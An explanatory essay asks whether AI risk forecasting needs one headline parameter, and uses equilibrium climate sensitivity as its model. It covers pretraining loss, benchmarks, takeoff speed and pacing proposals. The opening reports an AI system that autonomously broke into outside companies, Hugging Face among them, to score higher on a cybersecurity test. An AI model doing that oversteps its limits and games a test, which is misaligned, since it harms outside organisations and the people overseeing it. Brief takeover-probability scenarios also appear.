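# Should AI Risk Forecasting Agree on One Headline Parameter?

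## What kind of number could summarise AI risk

People who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach given abilities, how fast things will change after that, and how likely serious harm is. They publish their forecasts as dates, growth rates, test scores and probabilities, so it is often hard to tell whether two forecasts disagree. Climate scientists can compare forecasts more easily because, for more than four decades, they have summarised much of their uncertainty in one quantity, equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). ECS is the rise in global average surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles and the climate settles. It is a *headline parameter*, one agreed quantity that a field uses to summarise its forecasts and direct its research. AI forecasters have no such quantity, and whether they should agree on one is an open question.

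The question became practical in 2026. That summer an AI system, acting autonomously, broke into outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of them was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to pause its own model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said developers might have to pace their work. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing or gating development of the most capable ("frontier") AI until safety conditions are met. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals, the forecasting group AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when AI above a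 specified capability level may appear. Such a rule needs a way to determine which systems exceed that level.

One candidate is a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models on this measure and that the comparison inform shared safety standards. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), giving his company's figures on the same measure and his reservations about using it as a limit.

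### How developers build and test a model

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting them. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run the model. Companies buy it as chips and electricity, so managers can decide fairly directly how much to use.

Training starts with *pretraining*. The model receives a vast body of text, piece by piece, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then shifts the adjustable numbers slightly, so that the piece that really came next would have had a higher probability. After enough repetitions the model predicts well even on text that it has never met. *Pretraining loss* is its average error on such unseen text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, the loss is

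L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and *perplexity* is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were hesitating between two equally good candidates. At a probability of one quarter, the loss would be 1.39 and the perplexity 4. Lower is better on both scales, and since each number fixes the other they carry the same information.

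A pretrained model only continues text. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring process rewards good results, and training makes whatever led to those results more likely. According to Kaplan, RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. RL can add a lot of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of that gain came from RL.

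To find out what the finished model can do, researchers run it on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam released in 2020 on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4, GPT-4o 88.7 (in 2024) and GPT-4.1 90.2 (in 2025). About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93 per cent. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when scores get this close to the ceiling, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

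### What forecasters predict, and in what form

An arrival forecast gives a date for a stated ability, and that date depends heavily on which ability the forecaster chooses. The AI Futures Project uses defined milestones. "Automated Coder" is AI that fully automates software engineering, and "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The time between two such milestones is one way to express *takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly AI moves from one defined level of ability or economic effect to a much higher one. Takeoff might be quick because AI can help with AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an introduction for lay readers, describes three possibilities. If past progress does not speed up future progress, there is no takeoff and the field moves at a constant rate. In a gradual takeoff, early systems speed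 up research a little and later ones do most of the research, so the last stages take far less time than the first. In a sudden takeoff, a single insight lifts AI from far below human level in one jump.

Forecasts of harm estimate the probability of outcomes ranging from large-scale misuse of AI to a permanent loss of human control. They depend on the other two forecasts and on what people do in the meantime. In an example from the AI Futures Project, the passage from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover. In the same example, regulation lowers that chance to around 40 per cent. The group is highly uncertain about the real figures and offers these only as an illustration, but they show that "the probability of catastrophe" has no single value unless the assumed policy is specified.

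Few forecasters would be confident in a single date or value, so they spread probability over the possible answers. The result is a *probability distribution*. The *median* is the point with half the probability on either side, and the *tails* are the far ends, where the unlikely outcomes lie. One example is ECS, the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, put its best estimate at 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The IPCC's very likely range runs from the 5 per cent point of the distribution to the 95 per cent point, which leaves about one chance in twenty that ECS is above 5 °C. The distribution is also lopsided, since the top of that range is two degrees above the best estimate and the bottom is only one degree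 below it. Someone who designs sea walls may care more about the upper tail than about the middle.

Forecasters have a technical reason to report the median when they predict the arrival date of an AI ability. Anyone who gives some probability to the ability never arriving has no average date, but still has a median as long as that probability is under one half. But the median omits much of the information in a forecast. Suppose two people both give a median of 2035 for some dangerous ability, but one sees a 10 per cent chance of it arriving before 2029 and the other sees a 1 per cent chance. A minister who must decide whether to have emergency plans ready by 2028 should react very differently to the two forecasts.

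### Four kinds of number

Numbers that might summarise AI risk differ in what sort of thing they are, and climate science has a familiar example of each sort.

| Kind of number | What it is | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural parameter | How strongly one quantity responds to another | ECS, the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide | Compute-to-capability elasticity, the percentage change in a capability measure for a one per cent change in compute |
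| Measured index | A number read off existing systems | The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air | A benchmark score, or pretraining loss |
| Forecast summary | A number taken from a probability distribution over future events | The central estimate of warming by 2100 on a given path of emissions | The median arrival date of a stated ability |
| Limit | A value that people agree not to cross, or to cross only on conditions | 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures | A level of capability that developers agree not to pass without safeguards |

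Climate policy needs several of these at once. Governments want to keep warming under 2 °C, but they have no direct control over temperature. They can influence emissions, and through emissions the concentration of carbon dioxide, which instruments read every day. The usual translation, according to an article that the website Skeptical Science quotes, was that staying under 2 °C meant staying under 450 parts per million. The translation runs through ECS. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone, starting at a pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million, is

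warming = ECS × log₂(450 ÷ 280) ≈ 0.68 × ECS

With an ECS of 3 °C this comes to 2.1 °C, almost exactly the limit. An ECS of 2 °C gives 1.4 °C, and one of 5 °C gives 3.4 °C. This spread supports the doubt, raised in the same article, about how solid the link between the two figures was. Instruments measure the index very precisely, but the very likely range for ECS, the structural parameter, spans a factor of two and a half.

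A number can rank AI models correctly and still be a poor measure of how fast they are improving. MMLU put OpenAI's models in the right order for years, but its scores were a misleading measure of speed. They rose by 42.5 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then by 3.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Progress appeared to nearly stop largely because GPT-4 already answered most of the questions correctly, which left little room for the score to rise.

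Pretraining loss has no such ceiling nearby, and researchers find it useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Kaplan calls loss an "excellent research tool", useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says in the same passage that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan's two views are consistent, because developers have little reason to behave differently when a researcher tracks a number, but a regulatory limit gives each of them a reason to look for gains that the number does not measure.

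Limits can also fail in the opposite way, by tracking what people care about so closely that nobody can check them. The AI Futures Project considers requiring companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers, which leaves less for building stronger models. Auditors could verify this, but the pace of progress is only a rough proxy for danger. The group therefore also considers capping the risk itself, for instance at a 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. It thinks this would be the better rule if governments could implement it competently. However, the cap would depend on the judgement of outside assessors, and the companies would have strong reason to pressure them.

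Some limits contain no number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the AI abilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Agreeing on the quantity and agreeing on its value

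People can agree on which quantity to estimate and still disagree about its value, as climate scientists did for decades with equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). A figure in the IPCC's 2021 report traces estimates of ECS from the Charney Report, which a panel of American scientists wrote in 1979, through the IPCC's own successive assessments. The 2007 assessment gave a most likely value of about 3 °C. The next one still included ECS but gave no most likely value because different lines of evidence disagreed, as explained in a footnote that Pearce (2013) highlighted. The 2021 report restored the best estimate of 3 °C.

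A shared quantity makes this kind of dispute easier to conduct because both sides can see how much their disagreement changes the forecast. The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British think tank critical of mainstream climate policy, published a report by Nicholas Lewis and Marcel Crok that argued for lower climate sensitivity. In *Comments on the GWPF climate sensitivity report*, the climate scientist Piers Forster said he thought their methods gave underestimates. But he could also put their numbers into the standard calculation, and he pointed out that even their best estimates implied around 3 °C of warming by 2100 on a high-emissions path.

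People who haven't agreed on which quantity they are estimating may seem to disagree when they don't. In *Climate sensitivity*, Rovang counts four quantities that go by that name, each describing the response to doubled carbon dioxide at a different stage and with different feedbacks. Two scientists who quote different figures may therefore be answering different questions. AI forecasters have the same problem with "artificial general intelligence". Some use the term for a technology that keeps ordinary economic growth going a little longer, and others for something closer to an alien civilisation, so a gap of several years between two median dates may reflect only the difference in meaning.

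How people can agree on a value also depends on the kind of number. The value of a structural parameter is a fact about the world, so enough evidence should bring people to agree on it. For a measured index, they only need to measure in the same way. Forecasters who share all their data can still reach different medians because they disagree about how well the past predicts the future. A limit is a choice that evidence can inform, but the parties have to negotiate it. OpenAI's proposal has not reached that stage. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, observes that Pachocki named a quantity without saying where the first limit should be. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not say either when they took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports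 that in their statement they tied the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, but did not say who would check that developers kept to it.

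## What equilibrium climate sensitivity is and how it is estimated

The formula for ECS comes from the planet's energy budget. The Earth absorbs sunlight and sends energy back to space as heat radiation. Extra carbon dioxide holds back some of the outgoing heat, so the planet takes in more energy than it loses and warms. A warmer planet radiates more, and the warming stops when losses match gains again. Climate scientists write this as

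N = F − λΔT

- N is the net flow of energy into the planet, in watts per square metre (W/m²).
- F, the *forcing*, is the imbalance that the extra carbon dioxide would cause before the surface had warmed at all.
- ΔT is the warming of the surface, in °C.
- λ, the *feedback parameter*, is the additional energy that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming.

At present N is above zero. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, put it at 0.79 W/m² for 2006 to 2018. Most of that energy went into the oceans. Once the oceans finish warming, N is zero and F = λΔT. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is therefore the forcing from the doubling, F₂ₓ, divided by λ:

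ECS = F₂ₓ ÷ λ

Scientists have known F₂ₓ fairly well for decades. The 1979 Charney Report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, gave about 4 W/m², and Forster and colleagues give 3.93. With that forcing, an ECS of 3 °C corresponds to a λ of about 1.3. A smaller λ means a higher sensitivity, because a planet that loses less extra energy per degree has to warm further before its energy budget balances. Scientists have disagreed about ECS almost entirely because they have disagreed about λ.

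### Feedbacks

If doubling carbon dioxide changed nothing but the temperature, the surface would warm by about 1.2 °C. Most of the warming beyond that comes from *feedbacks*, which are changes caused by warming that then increase or reduce it.

Water vapour makes the largest contribution, because warmer air holds more moisture and moisture absorbs heat radiation. Researchers usually count this feedback together with the lapse-rate feedback, which partly offsets it and comes from a change in how quickly air cools with height. Melting snow and sea ice also amplify warming by uncovering darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. (ECS leaves out the great ice sheets, which take millennia to respond.) Clouds are harder to assess because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat, so their effect depends on which clouds change and how. Forster and colleagues conclude that clouds very probably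 amplify warming, by 0.42 W/m² per degree, but their range is −0.10 to 0.94. Clouds remain the largest source of uncertainty in λ.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, express all the feedbacks as one fraction, f. The total warming ΔT equals the warming without feedbacks, ΔT₀, plus a fraction f of the total itself. So ΔT = ΔT₀ + fΔT, which rearranges to

ΔT = ΔT₀ ÷ (1 − f)

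Suppose f is 0.5. The first 1.2 °C of warming brings another 0.6 °C, which brings another 0.3 °C, and so on until the total reaches 2.4 °C. With f at 0.6 the total is 3.0 °C, and with f at 0.7 it is 4.0 °C.

The total feedback fraction is the sum of the fractions for separate feedbacks. Roe and Baker quote two sets of estimates, from Colman (2003) and Soden and Held (2006), each based on a different group of climate models. The margins are one standard deviation.

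| Feedback | Colman | Soden and Held |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour and lapse rate | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Clouds | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.12 |
| Snow and ice | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Total f | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Resulting ECS | 4.0 °C | 3.2 °C |

The amounts of warming do not add up in the same way. In Colman's figures, cloud feedback alone would raise the warming from 1.2 °C to about 1.4 °C, but with the other feedbacks already at work, it raises the warming from about 2.6 °C to 4.0 °C. An error in the cloud estimate therefore changes the warming far more when the other feedbacks are strong.

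### Why the range has a long upper tail

Equal changes in f produce unequal changes in ECS. Lowering f from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces ECS from 3 °C to 2 °C, but raising f from 0.6 to 0.8 increases ECS from 3 °C to 6 °C. Symmetrical uncertainty about f therefore produces a lopsided distribution for ECS, with a long tail of high values. Roe and Baker illustrated this with a bell curve for f that had a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of the climate models of the time. The resulting distribution for ECS has a median of 3.4 °C, with a 5 per cent chance of less than 2.1 °C and a 5 per cent chance of more than 8.6 °C (Roe and Armour, 2011, *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*).

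Roe and Baker also concluded that learning more about feedbacks would do little to narrow the range. They found that reducing the uncertainty in f barely changed the probability that ECS lies between 4.5 and 8 °C, just above the IPCC's range. They expected the next IPCC report to give much the same range as the 2007 report.

In *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* (2009), Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau accepted the lopsided shape but rejected this conclusion. They confirmed that the probability of an ECS between 4.5 and 8 °C stays between 18 and 20 per cent as the standard deviation of f falls from 0.20 to 0.10. But they argued that the probability of a fixed band is a poor measure of uncertainty. Almost none of a very narrow distribution reaches the band, and much of a very wide one lies beyond it. Between those extremes the probability hardly changes, whatever quantity is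 being estimated. When the standard deviation of f is 0.05, Roe and Baker's formula gives a probability of only about 5 per cent. Hannart and colleagues showed that, on ordinary measures of spread, the uncertainty in ECS shrinks almost in proportion to the uncertainty in f.

Roe and Armour replied that the distribution would stay lopsided after any realistic reduction in uncertainty. With the standard assumptions, the 95 per cent point is four times as far above the median as the 5 per cent point is below it, and it is still twice as far when the uncertainty in f is roughly halved. They also called the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C "stubbornly persistent", but that is only partly right. In their model, cutting the uncertainty from 0.13 to 0.07 lowers that chance from about 26 per cent to about 12 per cent. Hannart and colleagues were therefore right that research could narrow the distribution,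 though Roe and Baker were right about its shape.

### A century of estimates

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first well-known estimate in 1896. He calculated 5 to 6 °C by hand from measurements of how carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a computer model of a single column of air. They held relative humidity constant, so that water vapour increased as the air warmed, and found about 2 °C.

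By 1979 researchers had three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, and the Charney panel spent five days in July reviewing them. The more realistic models gave between 2 and 3.5 °C. The panel looked for physical effects that the modellers might have missed and found none that could make the warming negligible. It settled on near 3 °C with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way, a wider range than the models had produced.

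That range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C lasted a long time. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007, then lowered it back to 1.5 °C in 2013, much as Roe and Baker had expected. Social habits among researchers may have helped keep the range fixed, but it was also physically difficult to narrow, because no single method could exclude high values.

One method, the study of *processes*, is to estimate each feedback separately from models, satellite observations and detailed simulations of clouds, then add them up. Forster and colleagues get a λ of 1.16 this way, with a very likely range of 0.51 to 1.81. Dividing 3.93 by those limits gives an ECS of 2.2 to 7.7 °C.

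Researchers can also estimate ECS from the *instrumental record*, the measurements of temperature since the nineteenth century. They rearrange the energy balance so that it contains only quantities from the recent past:

ECS = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ (F − N)

Roe and Armour used a warming of 0.76 °C and an F − N of 0.90 W/m². With F₂ₓ at 3.7 W/m², this gives a sensitivity of about 3.1 °C. But the 0.90 had a margin of error of 0.55 W/m², mainly because nobody knew how much cooling had come from aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution that reflect sunlight. If aerosols had cancelled most of the greenhouse forcing, a small net forcing would have caused all the observed warming, and the climate would be very sensitive. Roe and Armour's 5 to 95 per cent range ran from 1.5 to 12.1 °C. Other teams used different models and data, and their estimates varied widely. *An observation-based scaling model for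 climate sensitivity estimates* lists several ranges, including 0.9 to 3.2 °C and 2.1 to 7.1 °C.

*Past climates* provide a third line of evidence. Researchers estimate how much colder an ice age was and how much the forcing differed, then divide the first by the second. Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide*, compared the last ice age with the present warm period and obtained 3 °C, give or take 1 °C. It helps the estimate that the changes in temperature and forcing were large, but nobody measured them at the time. Researchers therefore infer temperatures from substitutes such as chemical traces, which *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* (2025) notes sometimes takes strong assumptions.

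### How researchers narrowed the range

The methods have different weaknesses, so a value of ECS that one of them cannot exclude may fit badly with the others. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) calculated how probable each body of evidence would be at each possible value of ECS, then multiplied the results. As an invented example, suppose the process evidence would be half as probable with an ECS of 5 °C as with 3 °C, and the evidence from past climates one-fifth as probable. Together they would be one-tenth as probable, so 5 °C would lose most of its support even though neither line of evidence had excluded it.

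The multiplication is valid only if the lines of evidence do not share errors, and Roe and Armour warned in 2011 that this would be hard to establish. Sherwood and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation under other plausible assumptions. Their main result was a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and in those tests the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. Each of the three lines was difficult to reconcile with an ECS below 2 °C. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C came from past climates. In Carbon Brief's *Why low-end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out*, members of the team explain that they worked out which values each line could limit before combining the lines.

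The IPCC followed a similar approach in 2021 and halved the width of its likely range, from 3 °C in 2013 to 1.5 °C. Progress on clouds contributed to this. Forster and colleagues report that uncertainty in the cloud feedback had fallen by about half since the previous assessment. The newest climate models gave a range that was wider and higher on average, but Forster and colleagues did not simply adopt it. Some of the most sensitive models matched recent warming and past climates less well. Forster and colleagues still could not rule out an ECS above 5 °C, and they had only medium confidence in the upper end of their very likely range.

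Later studies have both raised and lowered the estimate. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite observations of ice in clouds with eight climate models and found that the models had too little ice. When a cloud warms and its ice turns to liquid, it reflects more sunlight, so models with too little ice understate this cooling effect. Correcting for this reduced the overall cloud feedback from 0.54 to 0.30 W/m² per degree, the median ECS from 3.2 to 3.0 °C, and the likely range from 2.6–4.0 °C to 2.5–3.7 °C. The ECS range narrowed even though the margin of error on the cloud feedback grew from 0.29 to 0.37. The gain formula helps explain this, because the same error in f changes ECS less when f is smaller. The correction relies on a pattern across only eight models, though Zhou and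 colleagues found similar results with three satellite datasets.

According to Passenier, in *Equilibrium global warming*, Hansen and colleagues used evidence from past climates in 2023 to arrive at a much higher estimate of 4.8 °C, give or take 1.2 °C. This conflicts directly with Sherwood and colleagues, who had relied on past climates as their best evidence against such values. They may disagree because researchers do not know precisely how cold the last ice age was, a problem Hansen and colleagues pointed out in 2013. The upper tail is shorter than it was in 2007, but it still depends on how researchers judge such uncertain evidence.

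### How constant the feedback parameter is

Dividing F₂ₓ by λ assumes λ is constant, but λ varies with where the warming happens. If the western tropical Pacific warms most, low clouds tend to increase over the cooler water farther east and reflect more sunlight. If the eastern Pacific warms, those clouds thin out. Climate scientists call this the *pattern effect*. *Sea ice pattern effect on Earth's energy budget* (2025) accounts for it by adding a term, P, to the energy balance, so that N = F − λΔT + P plus a small remainder. P is the change in energy flow that arises because the current pattern of sea temperatures and sea ice differs from the one carbon dioxide would produce in the long run.

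The effect can be large. Smith's *Emergence of a non-linear global surface air temperature response* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Meyssignac and colleagues in which λ varied between 1.0 and 3.2 from 1970 to 2005, as a natural cycle in the Pacific shifted the pattern of warming. With those two values, the formula gives an ECS of 3.9 °C or 1.2 °C, depending on the years chosen. This helps explain why estimates from the instrumental record had been lower than others. Forster and colleagues expect the pattern to change over the coming decades in a way that amplifies warming. They therefore use the record to set the lower end of the ECS range, but do not rely on it alone for the upper end, as the IPCC had done in 2013.

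λ also depends on how warm the planet already is. Forster and colleagues conclude from models and past climates that the planet will lose less additional energy per degree as it heats up. Anagnostou, John and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy evidence for state-dependence of climate sensitivity in the Eocene greenhouse*, found signs of the same dependence in the Eocene, a hot period that ended about 34 million years ago. A second doubling of carbon dioxide might thus cause more warming than the first. ECS remains a definite quantity because its definition specifies the starting point, the pre-industrial climate, and waits for the climate to settle. Variation in λ makes ECS harder to estimate from any other period, and makes it less reliable for predicting what happens far beyond one doubling.

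Smith thinks that the change has already begun. He fitted a curve to data from 1977 to 2025 and found that temperature rose roughly as the 1.9th power of the forcing, whereas a constant λ would give something close to a straight line. His model projects temperatures for 2041 to 2060 that are 0.6 °C above the IPCC's best estimate. But it assumes that the deep ocean stays at a constant temperature, and Smith says that the long-run warming in his model is not the warming that defines ECS. His result bears on how fast the surface may warm in the next few decades and does not change the ECS estimate of about 3 °C.

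## How climate sensitivity came to organise research and policy

Climate modellers first used equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) to compare their models with one another. People then found several new uses for the number, and by 1995 the chairman of the IPCC was presenting it to governments as an estimate of how the Earth itself would respond to carbon dioxide.

### From a test of models to a property of the planet

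A climate model contains equations for winds, clouds, ice and radiation, and two research groups may write many of them differently. To see how much these differences mattered, modellers needed an experiment that every group could run. They let a model settle with a normal amount of carbon dioxide, let it settle again with twice as much, and subtracted the first average temperature from the second. *Boundary Objects*, Lahn's chapter on how certain concepts connect the IPCC with policymakers, describes this early use of climate sensitivity as a heuristic tool. A group whose model warmed by 4 °C learned how that model behaved, without having to claim that the planet would warm by the same amount.

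Modellers kept using the number this way after it had become famous. Before the IPCC's *Workshop on Climate Sensitivity* (2004), the organisers sent the same questions to every modelling group that planned to attend. They asked how much each model warmed after a doubling of CO2, how that compared with the model's previous version, and what had caused any change. The new models warmed by 2.6 to 4.0 °C, compared with 2.0 to 5.1 °C for the previous generation. Many groups traced the changes to how their models handled clouds, though some had altered so much at once that they could not identify a cause. The participants thought it too early to say that the range had really narrowed.

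People outside modelling wanted to know how much warming to expect, so the scientists who wrote assessment reports began to use ECS as shorthand for the likely size of climate change. Once they had stated it as an estimate for the real climate, it could be tested against evidence from outside the models. For example, the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in testimony on climate policy (*Testimony of Stephen H. Schneider*) that if doubling carbon dioxide caused ten degrees of warming, the ice ages should have been colder than they were. If it caused half a degree or less, their coldness would be hard to explain. The best match was 2 to 3 °C. This check assumes that climate sensitivity is a property of the planet itself.

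ECS also became an input to other models. A full climate model takes too long to run for hundreds of emissions paths, so researchers built simple models around the planet's energy balance. The user supplies a path for carbon dioxide, which determines the forcing, and a value for ECS, which determines the feedback parameter. Another term, for ocean heat uptake, sets the pace of warming. By changing ECS, the user can make the simple model imitate a more or less sensitive full model.

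Economists combined simple climate models with estimates of the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They treated ECS as a key uncertainty from the earliest of these combined models. If damage rises with the square of warming, for example, raising ECS from 3 to 4.5 °C multiplies the eventual damage from doubled carbon dioxide by 2.25, which could make an expensive policy well worth its cost.

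In 1995 the countries that had joined the UN climate treaty held their first conference, in Berlin. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC, delivered the panel's statement. According to Lahn, Bolin's key messages included the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for ECS, and policymakers came to treat ECS as a measurable property of the climate.

### The range as an anchoring device

Lahn's account of these changes relies on *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*, a 1998 study by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues. They followed the estimate through two decades of scientific assessments and interviewed climate scientists to learn how 1.5 to 4.5 °C had survived while the models, data and theory behind it changed so much. The pattern they noticed continued after their study, as figures from four assessments show.

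| Assessment | Results from models | Stated range | Most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney Report, 1979 | 2 to 3.5 °C | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | near 3 °C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.9 to 5.2 °C | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2001 | 2.0 to 5.1 °C | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | none given |
| IPCC, 2013 | 2.1 to 4.7 °C | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | none given |

The range stayed the same, but its justification had to change. The Charney panel had set it by widening its models' results to allow for error. By 1990 some models gave results above the range's upper limit of 4.5 °C, so keeping the range required a judgement about how much weight the highest results deserved.

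The meaning of the 1.5 to 4.5 °C range also changed. The Charney panel attached no probability to its "probable error", but in 2013 the IPCC called the same range "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent. Newspapers changed the meaning too. In the mid-1990s Green Left, an Australian weekly, reported the range as the warming to expect during the next century. ECS does not specify when warming will occur, and the warming in any given century depends on how much people emit and how slowly the oceans heat up.

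Van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an *anchoring device*, meaning that a fixed pair of numbers held together groups with different interests while scientists kept adapting what the numbers stood for. They saw the range as an implicit social contract that let each group understand ECS in its own way as long as everyone kept the same figures. *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme's chapter on how the IPCC reaches agreement, cites the study for the point that the range anchored the scientific terms of the policy debate. A stable figure also made the science look reliable. John Houghton, who co-chaired the IPCC's scientific working group, told reporters in the mid-1990s that the essential story had stayed the same for five years despite great uncertainty.

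Twelve years later, the study's lead author used the word in a more negative sense. *Beyond consensus* (van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen, 2010) lists anchoring among the drawbacks of consensus-building, because experts who have to agree tend to stay close to whatever they agreed before. A range can be an anchor in both senses. If people outside a field have come to rely on it, the experts have another reason not to change it.

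### How one number served several groups

ECS is what sociologists call a *boundary object*, a thing or concept that several groups use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer proposed the term in 1989. Lahn explains that such an object has a loose meaning when groups talk to one another and a strict meaning inside each group. Modellers, economists and negotiators can all discuss an ECS of 3 °C while using the concept differently in their own work. For a modeller, ECS is the result of a specified experiment. An economist treats it as a setting to vary, and a negotiator may take it as the scientists' summary of how serious the problem is.

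Lahn adds that scientists treated ECS as an open question, valuable partly because of what they did not yet know about it, while policymakers treated it as something already known that could support decisions. Both views could coexist because ECS appeared to be a plain fact of physics, so neither group seemed to be interfering in the other's work.

Boundary objects can also break down. In 2007 the IPCC published a box of figures showing how far developed countries as a group would have to cut emissions to meet a temperature target. Negotiators at that year's UN conference in Bali used the figures as a common basis for discussing who should do how much. The scientists behind the box later calculated what developing countries would also have to do, and people began to dispute the numbers as unfair. Lahn concludes that the box lost its authority once everyone could see how closely its science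 and its politics depended on each other. ECS was easier to share because it never assigned a burden to anyone.

Lahn argues that once governments treated ECS as a property of the climate, they created a demand for scientists to estimate it more precisely. The timing of later work fits this. The US National Research Council held a workshop on estimating climate sensitivity in 2003, and the IPCC followed in 2004 with the Paris meeting, which it described as a keystone of preparations for its next report. The organisers relied on governments' nominations to find the roughly 100 experts who attended. One stated aim was to start a process for deciding whether the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C "remains appropriate".

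But modellers also had scientific reasons to study ECS, so the timing alone does not prove that policy drove their work. There is stronger evidence that policy shaped climate research as a whole. *Room for climate debate* (van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen, 2010) describes how the 1992 UN treaty, which committed countries to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, strongly guided the research agenda. Scientists spent much of the following years asking how much change was acceptable and how far emissions had to fall.

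### How far ECS itself moved policy

Bolin's statement in Berlin shows that governments heard the number, but not that they acted on it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, recorded other points from the speech, including rising emissions and aerosols masking some of the warming. Its *Summary report, 28 March* (1995) describes seemingly endless negotiations over whether countries' existing commitments were adequate, which ended in a mandate to negotiate action for the period after 2000. No value of ECS could settle these negotiations, because delegates with very different priorities had to agree on who would do what.

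A year later Bolin told the second conference that the public and policymakers most often asked him how climate change would be distributed around the world, according to the IPCC's *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2, Geneva July 1996* (1996). ECS is a global average, so it does not show that distribution. The summary does not include the estimate of ECS. The scientific finding Bolin stressed was that humans had a "discernible" influence on the climate.

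People could also accept the usual range and still oppose the usual policies. *From chicken little to Dr. Pangloss*, a historical study, reports that climate scientists in the early 1980s broadly agreed that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would cause 2 to 3 °C of warming, probably by the middle of the 21st century, with serious harm. A US committee under the physicist William Nierenberg challenged that consensus in 1983. But Nierenberg's son writes in *Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (2010) that the committee kept the standard range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in its report and considered the lower half more likely. He was defending his father's work, but his account suggests that the two sides disagreed less about ECS than about what to do.

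In *The Construction of Global Warming*, Demeritt (2001) writes that the 1988 heat wave and drought in North America arguably did as much to alarm the public as formal scientific advice. Van der Sluijs and colleagues observe that neither more research nor the IPCC's consensus reports reduced political conflict over climate change in the United States.

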